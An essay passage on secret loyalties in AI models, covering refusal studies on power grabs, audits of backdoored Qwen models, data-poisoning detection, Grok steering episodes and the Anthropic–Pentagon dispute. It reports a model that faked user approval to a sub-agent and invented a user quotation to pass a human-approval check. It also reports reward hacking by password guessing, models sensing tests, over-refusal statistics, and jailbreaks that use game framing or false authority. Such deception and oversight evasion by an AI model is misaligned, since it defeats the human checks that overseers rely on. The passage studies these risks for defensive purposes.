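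Anthropic's own tests suggest that a model can make fewer unnecessary refusals and also get better at avoiding behaviour that undermines democracy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports fewer unnecessary refusals than for the previous version. It also includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", which covers planning coups and self-coups, tampering with elections and spying on political opponents. In about 2,600 investigations on many subjects, another AI model set up a situation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Opus 4.8 had improved on this measure.

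Hall also wrote that Anthropic was using his test both to train and to evaluate its models. The system card says only that his test inspired the measure. If a company trains a model on the scenarios it will later use as a test, the model may learn to refuse those scenarios and little else. Hall wants more scenarios, and wants to keep them secret so that companies can't train on them.

Anthropic found that, even with these improvements, its models occasionally helped with extreme misuse, including attempts to develop autonomous weapons, without the user needing an elaborate trick. An occasional lapse may be enough for a plotter who needs one good plan, but it is less useful to one who needs thousands of drones to obey at once.

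### Ambitions that might be legitimate

Most people who want power are not planning a coup, and models often can't distinguish them from the people who are. Martorell and colleagues gave 24 models 576 requests from people who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's power or take that power for themselves. None of the requests named a method, so the models could not refuse on the grounds that the method was illegal.

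The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing any, 14.5 per cent in which someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6 per cent in which the user would take power from someone else. In the last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

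The models gave at least some help with most attempts to take power from a society, but this doesn't mean they would help with most coups. A minister who asks how to move decisions from local councils to the capital might be planning a routine reform or the first step towards a dictatorship, and refusing every such request would block a lot of normal politics.

The comparison between small and large targets is more informative than the refusal rates. The models also refused 20.3 per cent of sensitive requests unrelated to power, such as dark fiction, so some of their refusals reflect general caution. But refusals of those requests didn't rise with the number of people affected, so the models seem to treat taking power from a society as more serious than taking it from a colleague.

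Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once and switched off the models' reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models do before answering. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning reasoning on reduced refusals. A plotter who kept asking and used a reasoning model might therefore get more help than the models gave in these tests.

A foreign state can already get some of what it might want from a secretly loyal AI by asking an ordinary model. In tests based on more than 2,100 real influence operations by authoritarian states, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that most of 17 models would help with such operations at least some of the time. A government that wants propaganda for another country's voters may therefore not need to put an agent inside an AI company.

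### False authority and false stories

A plotter can also get around a refusal by making an order look acceptable. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Those that refused complied once the testers made the task look like a game.

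This experiment is closer to military work than Hall's scenarios, and it makes the lie about hostages in a parliament building look more useful. But the models were choosing targets in a test, and nobody asked them to overthrow a government. A military drone would also get information from its sensors and commanders that might contradict the lie.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. If a model accepts any claim to speak for the commander-in-chief, a plotter has less reason to give it a hidden loyalty.

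In a future army or company, an AI may receive many orders from other AIs. Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. They noted that this could give AI agents a reason to pose as humans.

Something similar but much more trivial has already happened inside Anthropic. A user asked Fable 5.1 to post a review of some code, and it passed the job to a second AI agent. That agent refused because the order hadn't come directly from a human. Fable 5.1 then started another agent, told it that the message came from the user and instructed it not to ask for confirmation. Anthropic's permission system blocked the command. In another case, Fable 5.1 invented a quotation from the user and so got past a check that required human approval.

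Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model outputs it monitored. The model was trying to finish its assigned task, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. But if an army relied on its AI systems to refuse improper orders from each other, it would need a way to check who had really given an order, because otherwise one compliant system could give all the others false approval.

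### Refusals that protect a usurper

After a successful coup, its opponents are the people who need help breaking the rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) studied how models respond to requests for help evading rules that didn't deserve obedience because they were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or should have allowed an exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. In most cases they discussed the reasons for doubting the rule, but this rarely led them to help.

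Not all of these rules came from tyrants, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would refuse to help a resistance movement. But it suggests that models often refuse because somebody is breaking a rule, and give little weight to who made it. A usurper who controls the government makes the rules, and would benefit from this tendency without retraining the models.

Models can also make it harder for people to organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that those from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

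If Singh is right that coups are coordination games, an AI that refuses to help people organise could protect a new ruler, because his opponents may never learn how many others would join them. A government could bring about such refusals by openly regulating what AI companies allow. China already requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, although Liu and colleagues can't show that this requirement caused the pattern they found.

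The researchers also found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. A high refusal rate may stop casual users but do little to stop a determined plotter.

### People who can remove the refusals

None of these refusals restrain someone who can use a helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 to test Opus 4.8, because it expected that version to be especially good at drawing out misuse.

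Hall accepts that his test can't measure what a person with special access could do. He wrote in Free Systems that the chief executive of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get round a model's guardrails. He therefore wants rules that restrain those people directly. An article in Lawfare similarly criticises treating Claude as a good person, because the power belongs to the company that builds, configures and sells it.

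Refusals therefore obstruct some plotters much more than others. An ordinary employee who can use only the released model may find that it refuses to help, while a chief executive can switch to a version that will. A president has to get such a version from a supplier. When Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A president who won such a dispute could have obedient AI openly.

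But a chief executive can't replace the model in a defence ministry's drones. If his company has trained the drones' AI to refuse to take part in coups, it should refuse to join his. He could deliver a model without that training, but the ministry might notice, and the drones would obey the ministry's officers as readily as they obeyed him. To get drones that refuse everyone else's coup and join his own, he would have to give them a secret loyalty. Detecting secret loyalties therefore becomes more important as models get better at refusing.

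### Looking for a loyalty from outside

Tests like Hall's would probably miss a secret loyalty, because a model could refuse every would-be dictator except the one it served. Lamerton and Roger tested how well auditors could find a loyalty by looking for it directly.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested three versions of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models were supposed to encourage a user towards extreme actions, such as political violence, only if the user already held extreme views and the actions would benefit one particular politician. All three did so in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met these conditions. They did so in at most one in 40 similar conversations that didn't, and in at most one in 100 where a different politician would have benefited.

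Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using black-box methods, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Five of these used prompts written in advance. In one, the auditor asked the model directly about its loyalties, and in another, the auditor wrote the start of an answer and let the model continue. They also used Petri, an AI auditor that conducts its own conversations with a model and adapts as it goes. They repeated the audits with different amounts of inside knowledge.

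| What the auditor knew | Detection with prepared prompts | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little different from an ordinary model |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Little different from an ordinary model |
| The conditions that activate the loyalty | 0% | Little different from an ordinary model |
| The politician it favours | 0 to 17%, depending on the method and model | Little different from an ordinary model |
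| Both the politician and the conditions | 18%, for the 7-billion-weight model | Loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of audits |

Knowing the politician's name helped auditors, but knowing only the conditions made no difference. This supports the idea that defenders should start from a list of people who might want a loyal AI. Even with the right name, though, the best single method found the loyalty only 17 per cent of the time.

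These experiments are small. Each result for one method, model and level of knowledge comes from 30 responses, so 17 per cent means five of them. No detections in 30 responses would be consistent with a true rate of about 10 per cent. But the first three rows of the table cover 1,350 responses across the three models and five methods, with no detections. That is much stronger evidence that these particular prompts don't work, though cleverer ones might.

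The last row also shows that an auditor who tests for loyalty to one person and appears to find it could easily be mistaken and accuse the wrong person. When the prompts described both the politician and the conditions, ordinary models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. The smallest ordinary model did so in 70 per cent of Petri's audits, more often than any of the three secretly loyal models.

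Lamerton and Roger reduced this problem by repeating the audit with other politicians' names. With prepared prompts, the 7-billion-weight model showed loyal behaviour 18 per cent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for four others. An auditor could in principle test every plausible combination of person and conditions, but with 25 suspects, 100 possible conditions and 20 audits for each combination, this would take 50,000 audits. With 2,000 suspects, it would take 4 million. The figure of 100 is invented, and auditors might not think of a real plotter's conditions. Lamerton and Roger think auditors would have to begin with the most likely candidates.

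AI companies run larger audits than this, but they can still miss rare behaviour. If a loyalty appeared in one investigation out of every 100,000, the chance of it appearing in an audit of 2,600 investigations would be less than 3 per cent. Anthropic describes this problem for rare behaviour in general, and calls it an inherent limitation of tests that only observe how a model behaves.

### Looking at the training data and inside the model

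Auditors do better when they can see more than a model's answers. Lamerton and Roger describe a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which some researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and others, with varying access to the model, tried to discover it. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Methods that examined the model's internal workings could recover the objective.

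Other researchers have identified models with backdoors using simple detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. It isn't clear whether these detectors would work on a model trained to defeat them. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine the internals of their own models, but they suggest that others should. A defence ministry might reasonably ask for access to a model's internals before buying it.

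Checking the training data seems promising too. Lamerton and Roger mixed harmful training examples with ordinary ones, took samples of 100 conversations, and asked another AI model to rate how concerning each conversation was.

| Harmful share of the training data | Conversations given the highest concern rating | How many were really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

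Even in the most diluted data, the monitor found one harmful conversation, which should be enough to start an investigation. Despite the dilution, the loyalty appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the conversations intended to activate it. Checking the data therefore revealed something that testing the same models with the prepared prompts almost entirely missed.

This would be harder for a real company. In each sample, the monitor also gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations. At that rate, people would have about 20,000 false alarms to investigate in a million conversations. The samples are far too small for a reliable estimate, but they show why precision falls as a plotter uses a smaller share of harmful data. There are fewer real examples to find, while the number of false alarms stays about the same. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers might disguise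 the data well enough to evade monitoring.

A recent mistake at Anthropic shows how easily training problems can get past a company, even when nobody is hiding them. Some exercises for training Mythos 5.1 to use a computer showed a login screen but gave no password, so they rewarded the model for guessing one. The habit spread to other computer tasks. Anthropic noticed during training and checked all its exercises of this type. About half encouraged some form of cheating or made it possible, and the company withdrew them from future training.

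Anthropic had tested new exercises before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the tricks. It had not rechecked the older exercises. The misalignment was accidental, and the company found it by reviewing what had happened in training. Someone planting a loyalty would try to make it harder to spot, and might be one of the people in charge of the review.

### From small models to a strategic loyalty

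Lamerton and Roger found that a model's narrow loyalty can remain hidden from auditors who only talk to the model, so passing a behavioural test is poor evidence that a model is honest. It is less clear what their results imply for an AI that could help its master win a struggle for power.

Their models reacted to a particular kind of conversation. They didn't have to choose the right moment for a coup, work out what the politician would want, or recognise an audit and behave differently during it. A leading model might do some of this much better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing a hidden side task without being caught, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a secretly loyal one might behave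 well during an audit.

But a loyalty useful in a coup would probably have to affect far more situations than the one Lamerton and Roger studied, which would give auditors more chances to see it. Their results also fit Kwon's argument that broader loyalties need more training data. One of their models needed fewer than 1,000 examples to learn to produce a fixed phrase in response to a fixed trigger, but about 60,000 to learn the narrow loyalty. Nobody can tell from three small models which of these effects would be larger in a leading model.

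The loyalty was also unreliable outside the type of conversation the models were trained on. It appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to activate it, but in only 40 to 50 per cent of the audits in which Petri was told exactly what to look for. In the models trained on diluted data, it appeared in three of 60 such audits. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could do better.

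How much this matters to a plotter depends on why the loyalty fails. If each drone in an army independently had a 45 per cent chance of obeying him, nearly half would obey, far more than the tenth that Davidson thought might be enough. But the drones would probably all run the same model and face the same unfamiliar situation, so they might all fail to recognise that the coup had begun. He could not have rehearsed the coup with the army watching.

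## Hidden and disputed steering in deployed AI systems

Some of the best-known cases outside the laboratory that resemble a secret loyalty involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Three times in 2025, Grok's behavior led users to ask whether somebody was steering it for political reasons. None of these episodes is a proven secret loyalty, and one probably involved no plan to steer it.

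### Three episodes with Grok

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credited screenshots of the instruction to a user called Wyatt Walls, who briefly got Grok to bypass it and insult both men.

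Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the instruction once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved at any point.

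Someone at xAI deliberately wrote an instruction that favoured Musk, the company's owner. Babuschkin said the employee thought it would help, and outsiders have only his word for that. If Babuschkin was right, Musk got some protection from criticism without having to ask for it, because an employee can guess what the boss would like.

The May episode was much more obvious. On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, and X users noticed the same day. The behaviour lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On Thursday night, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic.

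xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also started publishing Grok's prompts, IT-Online reported, so that the public could comment on every change. Someone clearly meant to change Grok's answers, but xAI didn't name the person or explain the motive.

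xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July. It sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own, which surprised some of the experts who saw it, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). By Friday several X users had posted examples, and the software developer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

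The result varied. Another user asked the same question, and Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side, despite the one-word limit.

Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt, which instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it sometimes looked for Musk's opinion when a user wanted Grok's. He thought there was a good chance nobody had intended this. The Decoder (2025) reported that by 13 July xAI had changed the prompt and promised to fix the model itself. Two days later, the company gave much the same explanation as Willison.

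*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model, evidently Grok 4, that systematically consulted one person's views as a reason to take the threat seriously. "Systematically" seems a little strong, because the behaviour changed with the wording of the question. If xAI's account is right, nobody caused the behaviour on purpose, so it wasn't a secret loyalty as researchers define one. It does show that a model can give one person's opinions special weight without being instructed to.

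### How long crude steering stays unnoticed

In all three episodes, users noticed within about a week, and each time something fairly obvious gave the behaviour away.

| Episode | Longest it could have gone unnoticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2025** | About a week, if xAI added the instruction when it released Grok 3 or later | Users could read the instruction. |
| **May 2025** | Less than a day | Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. |
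| **July 2025** | About two days | Grok showed users what it was searching for. |

A more careful plotter could avoid all of these clues. Training can change a model's behaviour without leaving an instruction for anyone to read, and a loyalty that affected only a few relevant conversations wouldn't show up in the model's answers about other subjects. *AI Integrity* describes systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard tests detect it fairly easily.

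Grok also had a huge number of users who could post what they saw and ask strangers to try the same question. Soldiers using an AI on a classified network can't do that. A crude bias in a military AI adviser might last much longer than a few days because fewer people would see it, and those who did might not be allowed to discuss it.

In February, Babuschkin said xAI's system was working as it should, since users could read the prompts and had caught the change. But quick discovery didn't stop xAI from having the same kind of problem less than three months later, when somebody changed the prompt again.

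The episodes did not shut xAI out of government work either. In an article about the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, Tom's Hardware reported that xAI was understood to have clearance for use on classified Pentagon systems. The public record shows little sign that exposure did xAI much harm, though a customer might reasonably forgive a chatbot's prompt that the company fixed within days.

### Limits that users couldn't see

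A company can also adopt a policy of hiding how it steers a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards that silently limited what the model would do for AI researchers and developers. Some of them accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it soon backed down (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, expressed the sarcastic hope that Anthropic wouldn't move on to sabotage that was undisclosed as well as silent. This suggests the company had disclosed the policy but didn't tell users when it was affecting their work. Anthropic had made the safeguards visible by 11 June, two days after the release.

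These limits restricted a type of work and didn't make the model serve anyone in particular, so they weren't a secret loyalty. But a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether it was the model's best. A plotter could hold back a model's best work in the same way. The Fable 5 case suggests that experienced users object quickly once they know about such limits, but it gives little evidence of how long they would take to discover unannounced ones.

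### A defence department's fear of its supplier

By June, Anthropic was in court with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department feared that the company might still influence Claude after the armed forces started using it.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated how AI could be used for surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

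On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The main evidence for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the department would be operating a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

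Michael said he doubted whether the software would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to how the department had used Claude.

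Anthropic replied that it had no technical way to do what Michael feared. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch" and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models. It told the California court that a model doesn't change after delivery, and that an update means training a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. It had no technical means of enforcing even its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

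### Two rulings on two laws

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It now argued only that it couldn't trust the company. The judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and doubted that they really feared sabotage. Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, and written "I think we are very close here".

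The judge also held that the law behind this designation was meant for covert acts and hacks, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result, voting 2–1 to uphold a second designation made under a broader law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic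 shapes each new version through training, and that the department couldn't keep using AI "trapped in amber".

Both sides seem to be right about the technology. Anthropic's evidence concerned the copy of Claude the department already had, while the appeals court was more worried about the next version. A company that can't alter a model it has delivered can still train the next one differently, and the department can refuse that model only if its tests reveal the change.

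The California court noted that the department hadn't explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. Those tests compare a model's behaviour on realistic prompts with a baseline, and laboratory experiments suggest that a model with a narrow planted loyalty can pass such tests. So the department had better grounds for worrying about AI suppliers in general than it gave in its memo. But this is no reason to suspect Anthropic more than the companies replacing it. The judge made a similar point when she wrote that many suppliers could try to introduce unwanted functions without detection.

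On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

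### Declared limits and hidden allegiance

The defence department could fight Anthropic's restrictions because it knew what they were. It negotiated over them for months, set a deadline, rejected them and turned to other suppliers. If Claude had been secretly loyal to Amodei, the department would have had no clause to object to and no particular reason to look elsewhere.

The restrictions ruled out two uses and didn't tell Claude to take Amodei's side in anything. By Michael's account, Anthropic came closest to asking for a role in operations at a meeting in December 2025, when its leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A general could reasonably refuse to fight on those terms, but Anthropic proposed them openly, so he could plan around them or buy something else.

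A supplier's limits can cause problems even when they are open. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. Replacing that product also takes time. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that US forces kept using it in the conflict with Iran after the Pentagon had ousted it. A customer in this position can't switch immediately, but it still has far more freedom than one that doesn't know it has a problem.

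The dispute might also affect how frank other suppliers are. Judge Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, wrote that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions. If the government can treat a declared limit as manipulation, a supplier that wants some influence over how an army uses its AI has less to gain by declaring its limits. A hidden limit would still be much more dangerous for the supplier if someone discovered it. But a government worried about secret loyalties should want suppliers to lose little by being honest, and the supplier in this case lost a great deal.

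### The cases nobody has found

Each of these cases became known because someone noticed the behaviour or the company disclosed it. A model with a working secret loyalty would look honest, so nobody would record it as an incident. The record is therefore bound to contain mostly crude cases, even if subtler ones exist.

When subtle attempts to steer AI systems are harder to find than crude ones, the known cases will, on average, overstate the share that are crude. As an invented example, suppose plotters made ten attempts of each kind, and each crude attempt had a 90 per cent chance of being discovered but each subtle one had only a 10 per cent chance. On average, the public would know about nine crude attempts and one subtle one, and might conclude that nearly all such attempts are crude. There would be about a 35 per cent chance that nobody had found any of the subtle ones.

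The detection times have the same problem. Users noticed Grok's behaviour within days, but a list of discovered cases leaves out any that are still hidden after two years. The Grok episodes show that people can catch crude steering quickly, but they don't show how long steering takes to catch on average.

Whether an attempt becomes public also depends on who makes it. *AI Integrity* describes how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave the model a backdoor that let users bypass its safeguards. Pliny worked alone and outside the company. A researcher who manages this has good reason to publicise it, but a foreign intelligence service would keep it secret.

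None of this is evidence that hidden loyalties exist. The lack of known cases could mean that nobody has tried to create one, or that somebody has succeeded without being detected. For the most sophisticated loyalties, the first explanation seems more likely so far, since models probably weren't capable enough until recently, if they are now. For narrow loyalties like the ones researchers have already built, the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that nobody has tried.

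Investigators can reduce the bias by looking for problems before anyone complains. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI said it had since extended the monitoring. If an agent had misbehaved in one of these gaps, there might have been no record of it, although the gaps don't show that any agent did. Random checks on models that nobody suspects would give a better idea of how common hidden steering is than waiting for users to post screenshots, but they could count only the kinds of steering they can detect.
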